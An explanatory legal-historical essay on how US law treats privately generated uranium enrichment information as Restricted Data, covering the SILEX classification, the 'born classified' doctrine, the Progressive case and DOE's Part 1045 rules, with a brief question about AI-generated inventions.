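# The classification of SILEX laser enrichment as Restricted Data, and what it implies for inventions made by AI systems

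## Restricted Data, uranium enrichment and the SILEX case in brief

In June 2001 the United States government classified parts of a uranium enrichment process that it had neither invented nor paid for. Silex Systems, a private company in Sydney, had been developing the process, called SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), since 1992. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) is a very short official notice with no technical detail. It announces that the Secretary of Energy has placed certain "privately generated information" about the process in a legal category called Restricted Data. Information is privately generated if a person or company produced it without a government contract.

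A commercial SILEX plant has been licensed but not built. On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, authorised Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) to build and run a $1.76 billion SILEX plant near Paducah, Kentucky, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). Silex Systems owns a majority of GLE.

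*A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, calls the case "the rarest of birds" in American classification policy. The case is rare because of a difference between two systems of secrecy.

### Two systems of secrecy

Ordinary classified information in the United States is called National Security Information, and officials classify it under an executive order. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets four conditions, all of which must hold. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The subject must appear on a list that includes military plans, cryptology and weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national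 security.

Silex's process would easily meet the subject condition, since the list includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, but it would not meet the ownership condition. The order in force in 2001 had the same ownership requirement. Under the 2009 order, officials must also leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, and no information may stay classified indefinitely. Officials set a date or event for release, and the usual limit is 25 years.

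Restricted Data rests on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced a first version of 1946. The Act's terms now stand in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for atomic energy. Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material;
- the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy.

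The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The category covers enrichment because of two other definitions. Special nuclear material includes plutonium and any uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235, and to "produce" it includes making new special nuclear material. Enriching uranium therefore counts as producing special nuclear material, and data about how to do it are Restricted Data unless the exception applies.

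The definition has no minimum level of enrichment, so it covers making power-station fuel as well as bomb material. It also applies regardless of who wrote the data down, who owns them, or how much harm they could do. The Act restricts nuclear information by default until an official releases it, whereas information under the president's order is open until an official classifies it.

### Born classified

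Lawyers and officials call this the "born classified" doctrine. Arvin Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his study of American security classification, that information fitting the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, without anyone having to classify it.

Suppose a retired chemistry teacher, who has never held a security clearance or read a secret document, works out a new and practical way to enrich uranium and writes it in a notebook. Under the doctrine, the page is Restricted Data as soon as she writes it, although no official knows that it exists. She has broken no law by having the idea because, as Quist points out, the Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data. But it does forbid communicating the data to people without authorisation, so she may not show the page to her brother or post it online. She might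 not have the right to keep the notebook either, because she has no clearance. If she had invented a new cipher instead, the president's order would not apply to it unless the government owned or controlled it.

Congress adopted such a broad rule partly because it could not draw a narrower one. The first draft of the 1946 Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found the boundary hard to fix, and the final version controlled nearly all of this information. The doctrine also assumes that a new discovery in this field might matter so much that control has to be immediate. If control began only after an official's decision, an inventor could publish first. Immediate control addresses that risk, but it also binds people who may have no idea that the rule applies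 to them.

How firmly the rule binds them is debatable. FAS calls the rule's use against SILEX "constitutionally questionable". Quist counts only one lawsuit in which the government tried to enforce control of Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. That suit, in 1979, concerned a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government abandoned it after others published much the same information.

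The Department of Energy (DOE), which inherited the power to classify and declassify this information from the Atomic Energy Commission, also applies the doctrine more gently than its name suggests. Its present rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), provide for an "initial determination", the department's first decision on whether new information is Restricted Data. Until that decision, new information that fits the definition counts as classified. But the rules add a test that the statutory definition lacks: officials must reasonably expect that unauthorised release would cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". If they have significant doubt about the need to classify, they may not do so. (For privately generated information the decision belongs to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy in person.)

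These two ideas are hard to reconcile. If information is Restricted Data at birth, an official can only recognise that status or release the information. Quist raised this objection to an earlier version of the rules, published in 1998, and doubted that the Act gives officials the discretion the rules assume. The SILEX case has the same ambiguity. The department's notice reports a decision "to classify", which suggests that the secrecy began in June 2001. On FAS's account, the technology was already classified because nobody had ever declassified it. If so, anyone who discussed the process before the notice appeared was handling Restricted Data without knowing it, whereas on the notice's wording they were free to talk.

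### Enrichment and the weapons problem

The Act singles out the production of special nuclear material because natural uranium is of little direct use in most power stations or in a bomb. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. More than 99 per cent is uranium-238, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a fission chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) gives that share as 3 to 5 per cent in the fuel for nearly all commercial reactors, and sets the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent. Material above that threshold is used mainly in naval reactors, nuclear weapons and some research reactors.

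The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A SWU is a unit of effort based on how much uranium a plant processes and how much the concentrations differ between its two output streams, one richer in uranium-235 than the feed and one poorer. It does not measure electricity use. Older gaseous diffusion plants, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, used far more power than centrifuge plants for the same amount of separation, according to the NRC's *Uranium Enrichment*. The Kentucky licence allows up to 6 million SWU a year and lets GLE enrich natural uranium to no more than 8 per cent, according to *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*, a report from the Bulgarian news site Fakti.

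A plant of this kind worries governments because fuel and weapons material differ only in degree. Some simple counting shows how close they are. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. To bring the mixture to 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel, an operator has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238. To bring it to 20 per cent, the operator has to remove about 965. So someone who already has reactor fuel has taken out roughly 85 per cent of the atoms that stood between natural uranium and the threshold of highly enriched uranium. (The count is idealised. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, and atoms removed are not the same thing as SWU.)

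The 8 per cent limit in Kentucky is a licence condition in a country whose regulator inspects enrichment plants. A government that obtained the same technology and kept inspectors out would face no such limit, so the details of an enrichment process can be sensitive even when its inventors want only to sell fuel. SILEX raised this concern early. In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, petitioned the NRC to weigh proliferation risk explicitly when considering the technology, as Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012) reported.

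DOE's rules treat enrichment as a special case for much the same reason. They presume that information about civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle is unclassified, but exclude enrichment technologies from that presumption.

### What SILEX does

Commercial plants today enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. An operator feeds uranium hexafluoride gas, a compound of uranium and fluorine, into a fast-spinning cylinder. Molecules containing uranium-238 are about one per cent heavier and drift towards the wall, while those containing uranium-235 collect nearer the centre. One machine separates them only slightly, so operators connect many machines and pass the gas from each to the next.

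SILEX uses the same gas as a centrifuge but relies on how its molecules absorb light. Molecules absorb light selectively, and those containing uranium-235 respond to slightly different light from those containing uranium-238. According to WKMS's public account, lasers make only the uranium-235 molecules vibrate, and the plant then physically separates them from the rest. Ideally, the laser acts on only one kind of molecule, whereas a centrifuge acts on every molecule in the gas and exploits a small difference in weight.

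In principle, that selectivity should save effort. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment*, from 2020, describes laser enrichment as more technically complicated than the alternatives but more efficient and less power-intensive. The Department of Energy says only that it could cost less. That caution seems right, because nobody has yet operated a commercial laser enrichment plant. GLE ran a large-scale demonstration in North Carolina in 2025, but Fakti reports that it still has to scale up the technology further and make a final investment decision. GLE hopes to start production by the end of 2030.

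Public descriptions of SILEX give about this much detail, probably because DOE's rules presume that general descriptions of how a nuclear material production process works are unclassified, but that details of its critical steps or components are Restricted Data. An official applying that distinction considers what the information would reveal to a reader. The U.S. Code likewise defines Restricted Data by subject, without mentioning an author.

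In 2001, governments could nonetheless notify and bind the inventor, a company based in Sydney. AI developers now offer systems that produce technical ideas for private users on request, without a government contract. If such a system produced a new and workable idea for enriching uranium, would the idea be Restricted Data from the moment it appeared, and who would have to keep it secret?

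## Private enrichment research and government secrecy before SILEX

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) knew from its first year that private inventors might produce Restricted Data, and for most of its existence it arranged things so that nobody had to rule on what would happen if they did. Richard Hewlett, chief historian at the Department of Energy, traced this history for a congressional subcommittee in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

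The Commission took the question to the Department of Justice in the summer of 1947. Attorney General Tom Clark replied that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant the 1946 Act to cover all atomic development, whether or not the government sponsored it. But he admitted that the Act was difficult to apply to private work, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words about the source of the information. The Commission passed his letter to its congressional overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but no amendment resulted.

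The doubt caused few problems while the Commission controlled nearly everyone in the field. Companies that saw Restricted Data in these years were government contractors, bound by contract to the Commission's secrecy rules. In April 1955, according to Quist, the Commission began to issue access permits, which let companies use restricted information for civilian business on similar terms. The Commission had opened large areas of basic science to outsiders in 1948, but it still restricted the properties of every element heavier than thorium, which effectively ruled out unclassified work on uranium. When the Commission asked outsiders to withhold information, they complied. In March 1950 it requested cuts to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and *Scientific American* deleted the sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed.

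Critics in the 1950s mostly attacked the breadth of the rule. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers in 1953, wanted atomic data to be "born free" unless Congress or the Commission had a specific reason to restrict them. A panel that reported to the Joint Committee in 1956 recommended confining the doctrine to nuclear weapons, which would have ended automatic secrecy for enrichment. The Commission's general manager objected that the change would move power over atomic secrets from a civilian agency to the military. Congress did not change the doctrine. It had already cut a clause from the 1954 bill under which classification would have lapsed after three years unless officials renewed it.

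### Company research on gas centrifuges

In 1960 several American companies, which Hewlett does not name, became interested in developing the gas centrifuge. The Commission could not easily refuse them, because private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and American policy was to win the world market in nuclear technology. But if centrifuges could produce uranium-235 cheaply in small plants, a government that wanted a bomb could hide its plant.

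The staff first proposed giving permits to companies that wanted to see the Commission's classified centrifuge data. In return, a company would follow the security rules, hand over all its technical data, and license its inventions to the government for a royalty. The staff noted that this plan would place no obligations on a company that wanted nothing from the Commission, and by November they had proposed applying the terms whether or not a company wanted government data. Several companies questioned the need for secrecy and the Commission's claim on their results. The Commission responded by adding a sentence that made this broader scope explicit, and the rule took effect on 20 April 1961.

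That sentence makes sense only if a company's own research produces Restricted Data. Hewlett observes that the Commission implied this without saying it. So companies could work on centrifuges, but in the Commission's view they needed its permit even to develop their own ideas.

By 1964 the Commission's contractors were so far ahead of private industry that the staff wanted to stop sharing any centrifuge data with companies. Their plan would have let companies continue their own research under a new, stricter regulation. The staff also considered forbidding any private person to pass on or receive Restricted Data about centrifuges, but rejected the idea because it would have raised, "in the sharpest focus", the question of whether the government was taking property without due process or compensation.

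Quist reports that in the mid-to-late 1960s the AEC asked four companies with access permits to discontinue their centrifuge research, and that they complied. The legal basis for the request is unclear. The permits must have given the AEC some leverage, since the companies had accepted its rules to get them. But the Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data, and the regulation meant to govern purely private work never took effect. Because the companies complied, the AEC did not need a legal basis, and the episode produced no ruling on whether it could have forced a company to stop.

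### The regulation that never took effect

The Commission came closest to stating its powers openly in a proposed regulation known as Part 26. In the July 1964 draft, it claimed authority over relevant information even if the people who produced it had never worked on a government atomic project. Anyone who wanted to share such information would have needed a permit, which the Commission would grant if sharing it did not endanger national security. The Commission first showed the draft privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body. Its members worried more about their trade secrets than about the Constitution, because in their experience the Commission sometimes let trade secrets reach competitors.

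The serious objection came from Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Department of Justice, who doubted in 1965 that the Act covered private information at all. He argued that control over private ideas would be a drastic step, and that Congress would have mentioned it where it explained the Act's other controls. He found no such power in the sections the Commission relied on. One was a statement of policy that granted no power. Another required security checks before a contractor or licensee gave anyone access to Restricted Data, which suggested that the Commission had no such control over people who were neither contractors nor licensees. The criminal provisions, in his view, dealt with treason and conspiracy.

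Franklin Parks, the Commission's expert on the permit rules, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit". But Congress had written the 1946 Act when the public badly wanted to protect the secret of the bomb, and Parks thought its information provisions had to be read together in that light. Hewlett's study contains one piece of evidence for this reading. In 1946 Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned the senators drafting the Act that the Espionage Act did not stop private persons from communicating militarily valuable information they had discovered themselves. The senators had therefore heard of this gap before their committee wrote its broad definition, but that does not show that they meant to close it.

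Justice Department officials eventually accepted the regulation on condition that the Commission remove its references to criminal penalties. The Commission published it for comment in 1967. The New York City Bar Association replied that the Commission's main basis for this major limit on private rights was that the definition did not mention government ownership, which the Association called "fragile support". It also thought the regulation violated the First Amendment by interfering with free speech and the Fifth by depriving people of liberty and property. The American Civil Liberties Union called the regulation a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech in advance rather than a penalty afterwards.

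To answer the charge of vagueness, the Commission's lawyers then had to define the secret subjects more exactly, but staff complained that each sharper definition left loopholes through which sensitive information might escape. They considered using "no-fund" contracts instead, under which the government pays nothing and the company agrees to follow the security rules. The Commission would then not need to prove that the Act gave it power over private data. The general counsel thought it "very unorthodox" to govern private individuals by making them sign contracts. In January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced by the latest draft, referred the legal questions to outside authorities, and the five-year effort ended.

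### KMS Fusion and an unnamed laser process

Late that year KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, consulted the Commission about its work on using lasers to start fusion reactions. The work had possible uses in designing thermonuclear weapons. Without Part 26, which would have covered the case, the Commission went back to the contracts its general counsel had disliked.

Secrecy News, a newsletter published by FAS, once called SILEX the only case in which the government had classified privately generated information. It printed a correction after hearing from two former directors of DOE's classification office. One of them, Bryan Siebert, recalled that officials had also considered some of KMS Fusion's technology classified in the early 1970s, "a long time before SILEX". Patent records support his recollection. Keith Brueckner, a KMS Fusion physicist, applied in July 1970 for a patent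 on fuel pellets for controlled fusion. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the government treated the application as Restricted Data and kept it under a secrecy order from October 1970 to October 1974. A secrecy order blocks both publication and the grant of a patent.

There is much less evidence for the other case. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who was director when Secrecy News printed the correction, said that offhand he knew of at least one other private technology that the government had classified, and described it as "AVLIS-like". AVLIS, or atomic vapour laser isotope separation, uses lasers on a vapour of atoms, whereas SILEX uses them on gas molecules. The newsletter doesn't give a date for the case or identify the process or its owner. If he remembered correctly, this is the closest known precedent for SILEX, though it is also the one the public knows least about.

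Patent files suggest that such cases were more common than either man's examples imply. Under the Act, inventions useful only in atomic weapons cannot receive a patent, but new ways of enriching uranium can, even if they contain Restricted Data. The Patent Office had to show DOE every application in this field, and DOE could then ask for a secrecy order. In 1979 DOE sponsored the renewal of 1,117 secrecy orders, 76 of them on privately owned applications, and it told the House Committee on Government Operations that every privately owned application under its orders contained Restricted Data. Some of the owners may have drawn on government information, and the count does not separate enrichment from reactors or fusion. Still, DOE had evidently found Restricted Data in dozens of inventions it did not own, without announcing any of them as it later announced SILEX.

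Secrecy orders on private patent applications lasted 11 years on average. Inventors could claim compensation, but the board that heard claims under the Atomic Energy Act had considered only two involving secrecy orders. It found no merit in one, and the other ended in a $120,000 settlement in which the inventor gave up all rights in the invention.

### The 1972 notice

The Commission also tried to get inventors to come forward. Weston-Dawkes told Secrecy News that there was "a long history of us going out to people" in the private sector whose work needed review, and he cited a 1972 public notice. In it, the AEC instructed "any person" working on isotope separation to notify the Commission whenever a separation process had been demonstrated, so that it could tell them how to classify and report the work.

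Under the notice, an inventor therefore had nothing to report until the process had separated isotopes. This was a practical threshold, since most ideas for separating isotopes presumably fail. But before reaching it, an inventor could hold information that was already secret under the born-classified doctrine and have no instruction to tell anyone. Because the notice applied to "any person", it covered inventors whether or not they had a contract or permit.

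It is unclear whether the notice still binds anyone. Weston-Dawkes cited it as an example of past practice rather than a rule in force. Testimony from 1980 is also evidence against treating it as a general duty. DOE witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations that no statute prohibited merely possessing Restricted Data, and that requiring private researchers to submit their work before publication was a particularly complex problem. The committee concluded that the government could not require private citizens who thought they held Restricted Data to submit it for clearance.

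The Act itself imposes a firmer duty. As the committee described the law in 1980, anyone who made an invention or discovery useful in producing special nuclear material had to report it to DOE within six months, unless they applied for a patent. The duty applies whether or not the invention has been demonstrated. Both reporting an invention and applying for a patent put it in front of officials who may find that it contains Restricted Data.

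### The *Progressive* case

These disputes all ended in agreement or silence, but a later one over the hydrogen bomb reached a judge. In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how the bomb works. A copy went to DOE to be checked for technical accuracy. Officials found Restricted Data in it and offered to help rewrite the sensitive parts, but the magazine decided to publish the whole article. On 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction forbidding it to do so.

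American courts are hostile to prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Justice Byron White thought the government had not met its burden, but he left open whether the result would differ if Congress had expressly authorised such restraints within appropriate limits.

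The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act was that law. The Act made it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. A separate section let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation before it happened. The government also argued that the Pentagon Papers contained historical information, whereas Morland's article contained technical information about weapons.

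The magazine replied that the Act covered communicating and disclosing information but did not mention publishing it, so Congress had not expressly authorised restrictions on publication. It also argued that the born-classified doctrine prohibited constitutionally protected speech by restricting everything within the definition, whatever its origin and however many people already knew it. Because ordinary citizens could not know which information officials had declassified, the magazine added, the law gave them no fair notice of what was illegal. Finally, it argued that Morland had only assembled information that any diligent reader could find.

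Judge Warren sided with the government. He held that the Act covered publication and was neither vague nor too broad, but he did not rule expressly on the born-classified doctrine. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He compared publishing it to publishing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government could prevent.

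The comparison is weak on immediacy. An enemy can attack a troopship as soon as he learns its sailing date. By the judge's own account, a country that had Morland's article would still have needed a large industrial base and skilled scientists. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose article on the case appears with the committee's report, made the related point that making a harmful act easier is different from causing it. The judge's better argument was that wrongly allowing the article might lead to deaths in a nuclear war, which would be worse than the magazine losing some of its freedom if he wrongly stopped it. But that reasoning would justify restraining almost any information about weapons if the imagined harm were large enough.

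The secret came out before an appeal court could rule. The Supreme Court declined to order a faster appeal, blaming the magazine's delays. In late August a California computer programmer, Charles Hansen, sent a letter containing much the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The appeal judges heard argument on 13 September. Two days later the government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter, but another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it the next day. On 17 September the government announced that it would give up both cases. Judge Warren's injunction no longer served a purpose. In the final settlement, a year later, the judge said the government would not prosecute anyone.

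DOE nevertheless regarded the case as a success. It told Congress in June 1980 that the born-classified concept was as vital as ever in an age of nuclear proliferation, and that the government had obtained court enforcement of the Act. Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the department's main weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. DOE's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, answered that this "may very well be true in this case as in other cases", though he denied any deliberate policy of frightening scientists. His answer fits the earlier record, in which the Commission had persuaded a magazine to destroy copies and four companies to abandon research without ever having to defend its powers in court.

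The House Committee on Government Operations did not resolve the dispute either. The court had agreed to release most of the sealed documents, but the committee had not received them by its deadline, so it set out the facts without judging the case. McCloskey added that Congress now had to deal with the uncertainty in the Act. The U.S. Code still defines Restricted Data in the same words.

### Old secrets and new inventions

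The *Progressive* case is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a private inventor. Secrecy News distinguishes disputes such as Morland's, which concerned information the government already had and had classified, from the classification of "qualitatively new inventions or developments". Morland had no access to classified documents, but he was describing a design that the government had built and kept secret for years, whereas Silex's engineers in Sydney were developing their own process.

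The born-classified doctrine treats information that an inventor works out independently the same as information stolen from the government. The government's lawyers told Judge Warren that even if parts of Morland's article were his original work, they would still be Restricted Data.

A new inventor, however, cannot use one of the magazine's main constitutional defences, that the information is already public. The government's case would also be weaker if the enrichment process were untested. In 1979 its experts could compare Morland's article with real weapons and swear that he had the principles right, but here officials would have to predict whether the process would work, whether anyone hostile could build it, and whether it offered an advantage over the methods those people already had. Justice William Brennan wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that the First Amendment does not allow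 restraints based on "surmise or conjecture", and a prediction about an unbuilt machine comes close to that. A process that had already separated isotopes, as the 1972 notice required, would give the government a stronger case.

Cheh doubted that the Act reached private inventions. She accepted that its definition was broad enough to include them, but argued from Supreme Court precedent that courts should not read such a doubtful power into a statute unless Congress had clearly granted it. Even if the Act did apply, she thought, DOE could not bar a private inventor from sharing information with people who lacked security clearances. Only the criminal provisions would apply, and those depend on what the speaker intends or has reason to believe. On this reading, the chemistry teacher with the notebook could show it to her brother, provided she had no reason to think the information would be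 used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Publishing it online would be riskier, because a prosecutor could easily argue that some foreign government would benefit.

No court has chosen between Cheh's reading and the government's. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) described the Secretary of Energy's classification of parts of SILEX as the first use of the Act in over twenty years against privately held information from outside government. A DOE official told the newsletter that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision.

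## The rules for classifying privately generated information, 1997 to 2026

The decision on SILEX followed a procedure that DOE had adopted only a few years earlier. Public interest groups had criticised the whole idea that private work could be Restricted Data, according to Secrecy News, and DOE responded with a rule on who could classify such work and how. The rule was section 1045.21 of a new set of regulations on nuclear classification, known as Part 1045, which DOE published on 31 December 1997. (Quist and Secrecy News date it to 1998.)

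The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), which was later rewritten, confirmed that DOE could classify Restricted Data that people had generated without a government contract. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy had to make the decision in writing and could not delegate it. DOE also had to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, whenever it classified private information. The notice had to protect both national security and the private party's interests.

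DOE kept the power, although the critics had objected to its having it at all. But a senior political appointee now had to take responsibility for each decision, and DOE had to tell the public that a decision had been made. These requirements constrained DOE more than earlier practice had. Under the 1997 rule, the Secretary or the deputy would apparently have had to sign a decision on each of the 76 private patent applications that DOE had under secrecy orders in 1979, and DOE would have had to announce each decision. The rule still set no deadline, gave the inventor no hearing, and did not mention notifying the inventor.

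The wording was also ambiguous about when private information becomes Restricted Data. One paragraph referred to classifying "RD which is privately generated", as if the information were Restricted Data before anyone classified it. The next paragraph said what had to happen for private information "to be classified as RD", as if classification gave it that status.

### The 2018 rewrite and the expiry date that never took effect

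DOE rewrote Part 1045 in December 2018, and the new version took effect in January 2019. The section on private information became 1045.90. In its published explanation, DOE said only that it had reworded the section for clarity. The new wording refers to classifying privately generated "information" as Restricted Data, replacing a phrase that implied the information already had that status. It also makes explicit that the public notice need not reveal any details of the decision. The only relevant comment DOE received on the proposed rewrite was about deadlines for freedom-of-information appeals, not this section.

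Some other changes matter more to inventors. DOE defined "initial determination" for the first time and added the risk of helping terrorists to its criteria. It raised the minimum protection from Confidential to Secret for documents awaiting a decision, because most Restricted Data is Secret. The old rule required authorised holders to submit information for review if they believed it might be Restricted Data. DOE thought such beliefs might be unreliable, so holders must now submit anything that potentially contains Restricted Data, whatever they believe.

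DOE amended Part 1045 again in June and November 2023, mainly, it seems, to update officials' titles and addresses. The notes in the Code of Federal Regulations show no amendment since 2018 to the sections on the criteria, the prohibited purposes or private information.

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered several agencies to set expiry dates for regulations made under certain energy laws, including the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published on 29 May, would have added a section ending Part 1045 on 13 July 2031 unless the Secretary extended it. DOE issued it as a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes an agency expects to be uncontroversial. Most of the regulations on DOE's list would have expired after one year, but DOE gave Part 1045 and six others five years because they help it protect its staff, facilities, materials and information.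 DOE withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026. This probably explains why the online code that day carried a banner about changes to Part 1045 in the previous two weeks but contained no new section.

A group of states commented, in a letter from the California Attorney General (2026), that under the direct final rule each regulation would lapse automatically unless the Secretary acted. DOE withdrew the rule after receiving adverse comments, according to *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), by the American law firm Foley & Lardner. By 6 August the banner was gone from the eCFR, the online edition of the code. But DOE had published a proposed rule alongside the direct one, also called *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) and with identical provisions, which was still pending when the firm wrote in July.

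If Part 1045 ever expired, private inventors would probably be worse off. The definition of Restricted Data would survive because it is in the Act, but the regulations' requirements for a personal decision by the Secretary and for public notice would lapse, as would their rule against classifying in cases of significant doubt.

### From the definition to the Secretary's decision

Suppose the chemistry teacher who worked out a new way to enrich uranium asks DOE to examine her notebook. Her method fits the definition of Restricted Data, as any enrichment method does, so officials must decide whether its release would pose an undue risk to the common defence and security. They judge the risk by working through three sections of Part 1045.

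Section 1045.75 prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They may not use classification to delay the release of information that does not need protection for national security or nonproliferation reasons, or that concerns only the environment or public or worker health and safety. They also may not choose an improper classification level to limit circulation unduly.

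The ban on classifying information to restrain competition could matter to the teacher if an established enrichment company stood to lose business to her method. But the ban concerns the officials' purpose, so a decision made for security reasons could still keep her out of the market. She would also find it hard to prove a bad motive from records she might not be allowed to see.

Section 1045.80 then lists subjects that officials presume to be Restricted Data or unclassified. Six subjects are on the secret side, most of them about weapons or military reactors, and fourteen are on the open side. These are the entries closest to enrichment:

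| Subject | Presumption |
|---|---|
| Basic science, including mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering | Unclassified |
| Properties of uranium and most of its compounds at standard temperature and pressure | Unclassified |
| General descriptions of nuclear material production processes and their theory of operation | Unclassified |
| Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technologies | Unclassified |
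| Reprocessing technology that does not reveal classified production rates or inventories | Unclassified |
| Details of the critical steps or components in nuclear material production processes | Restricted Data |

The exception for enrichment excludes it from the openness that applies to the rest of the civilian fuel cycle, but does not make everything about enrichment secret. The list does not settle the status of much of an engineer's work, which lies between general theory and critical details. The contrast with reprocessing is surprising, because reprocessing recovers plutonium, also a weapons material, from used reactor fuel.

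The teacher's notebook might contain a few pages of ordinary chemistry, a page on the general principle of her method, and the details that make it practical. On the presumptions alone, officials would release everything except the practical details, which are also what a customer would pay for.

But the line is harder to draw for a new process than for an old one. Everyone in the industry knows the theory of the gas centrifuge, so a general description of it reveals little. If nobody has thought of the teacher's method before, its general principle may reveal more than anything else in the notebook. Under the rules, a presumption is only a starting point, and the list does not settle the status of new information. The Director of DOE's Office of Classification may also classify new information in a subject that DOE has already declassified, unless that information is widespread in the open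 literature.

A notebook can contain classified information even if every fact in it came from a library. Under section 1045.130, combining two unclassified facts in a particular way can produce a classified statement. A large collection of unclassified facts can also merit classification because of how they were selected or arranged, or because the collection is so complete. Under this section, *The Progressive*'s argument that Morland had only assembled public information would not by itself show that the result was unclassified.

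Finally, officials weigh the seven criteria in section 1045.70:

- whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would damage the credibility of the system;
- whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures to an American weapon or otherwise endanger it;
- whether the information would significantly help potential adversaries to develop nuclear weapons, produce material for them, or make other military use of nuclear energy;
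- whether it would help terrorists to develop a weapon, produce nuclear materials or use special nuclear material in an attack;
- whether publication would harm American foreign relations;
- whether publication would benefit the public, including through education, debate and economic growth;
- whether publication would help a government programme by cutting its costs or making it more acceptable to the public.

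The section doesn't assign weights to the criteria. For a workable enrichment method, the third would probably matter most, because the method might help someone produce weapons material. The teacher could reply that cheaper reactor fuel would benefit the public, or that the idea would have been obvious to any specialist. Of the two replies, the second would help her more with DOE but less with investors.

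Under section 1045.70, the Director may not classify the information if significant doubt remains about the need to classify it. It is unclear what counts as doubt when nobody has tested the idea. A method that does not work would not help an adversary, so not knowing whether it works seems a good reason for doubt. But officials could be quite sure that the method should be secret if it works, and regard even a modest chance that it works as an undue risk. The criteria concern what the information would do for a reader, and they do not specify how likely the method must be to work.

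The Director decides whether to classify information from a government laboratory or contractor, but section 1045.90 reserves the decision on private information for the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. The requirement of undue risk and the list of prohibited purposes still protect the inventor, because they apply to any decision to classify. But the rule on significant doubt mentions only the Director, so the text does not expressly forbid the Secretary to classify private information in a doubtful case. Presumably the Director's staff would analyse the teacher's notebook in the usual way and advise the Secretary, who would then have little reason to classify it against their advice.

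### The status of private information before a decision

DOE's rules presume that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the Director makes an initial determination, but only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can classify private information. So it is unclear whether the teacher must treat her notebook as classified or may share it while she waits for one of them to decide.

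The case for provisional secrecy rests partly on how broad the rules are. The presumption has no exception for private work, and Part 1045 applies to "any person" who generates information that might be Restricted Data. The born-classified doctrine also supports provisional secrecy, because it controls information from the start so that an inventor cannot publish before officials act.

But other provisions suggest that the presumption does not cover the teacher's notebook. Section 1045.90 allows DOE to classify private information "only" through the Secretary's written decision, and a presumption that had the same effect without one would greatly weaken that safeguard. The eCFR defines classified information in this field as information "determined to be" Restricted Data, and nobody has yet made that determination about the notebook. The presumption also lasts until the Director decides,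 but the Director has no power to classify private information, so on a literal reading the presumption might never end.

In explaining the 2018 rewrite, DOE said the new definition of "initial determination" identifies the process by which new information becomes Restricted Data. DOE did not mention private inventors in that passage, so its explanation does not settle the matter.

The better view is probably that the notebook is provisionally secret, because a regulation cannot easily narrow a definition that Congress wrote. The Act's criminal provisions apply to Restricted Data as the Act defines them, so the lack of a signature would not necessarily protect the teacher from prosecution. It would help her argue that she had no reason to think she was doing harm, which those provisions make relevant. (If her method happened to match one that DOE had already classified, her position would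 be weaker, because the information would not be new to DOE.)

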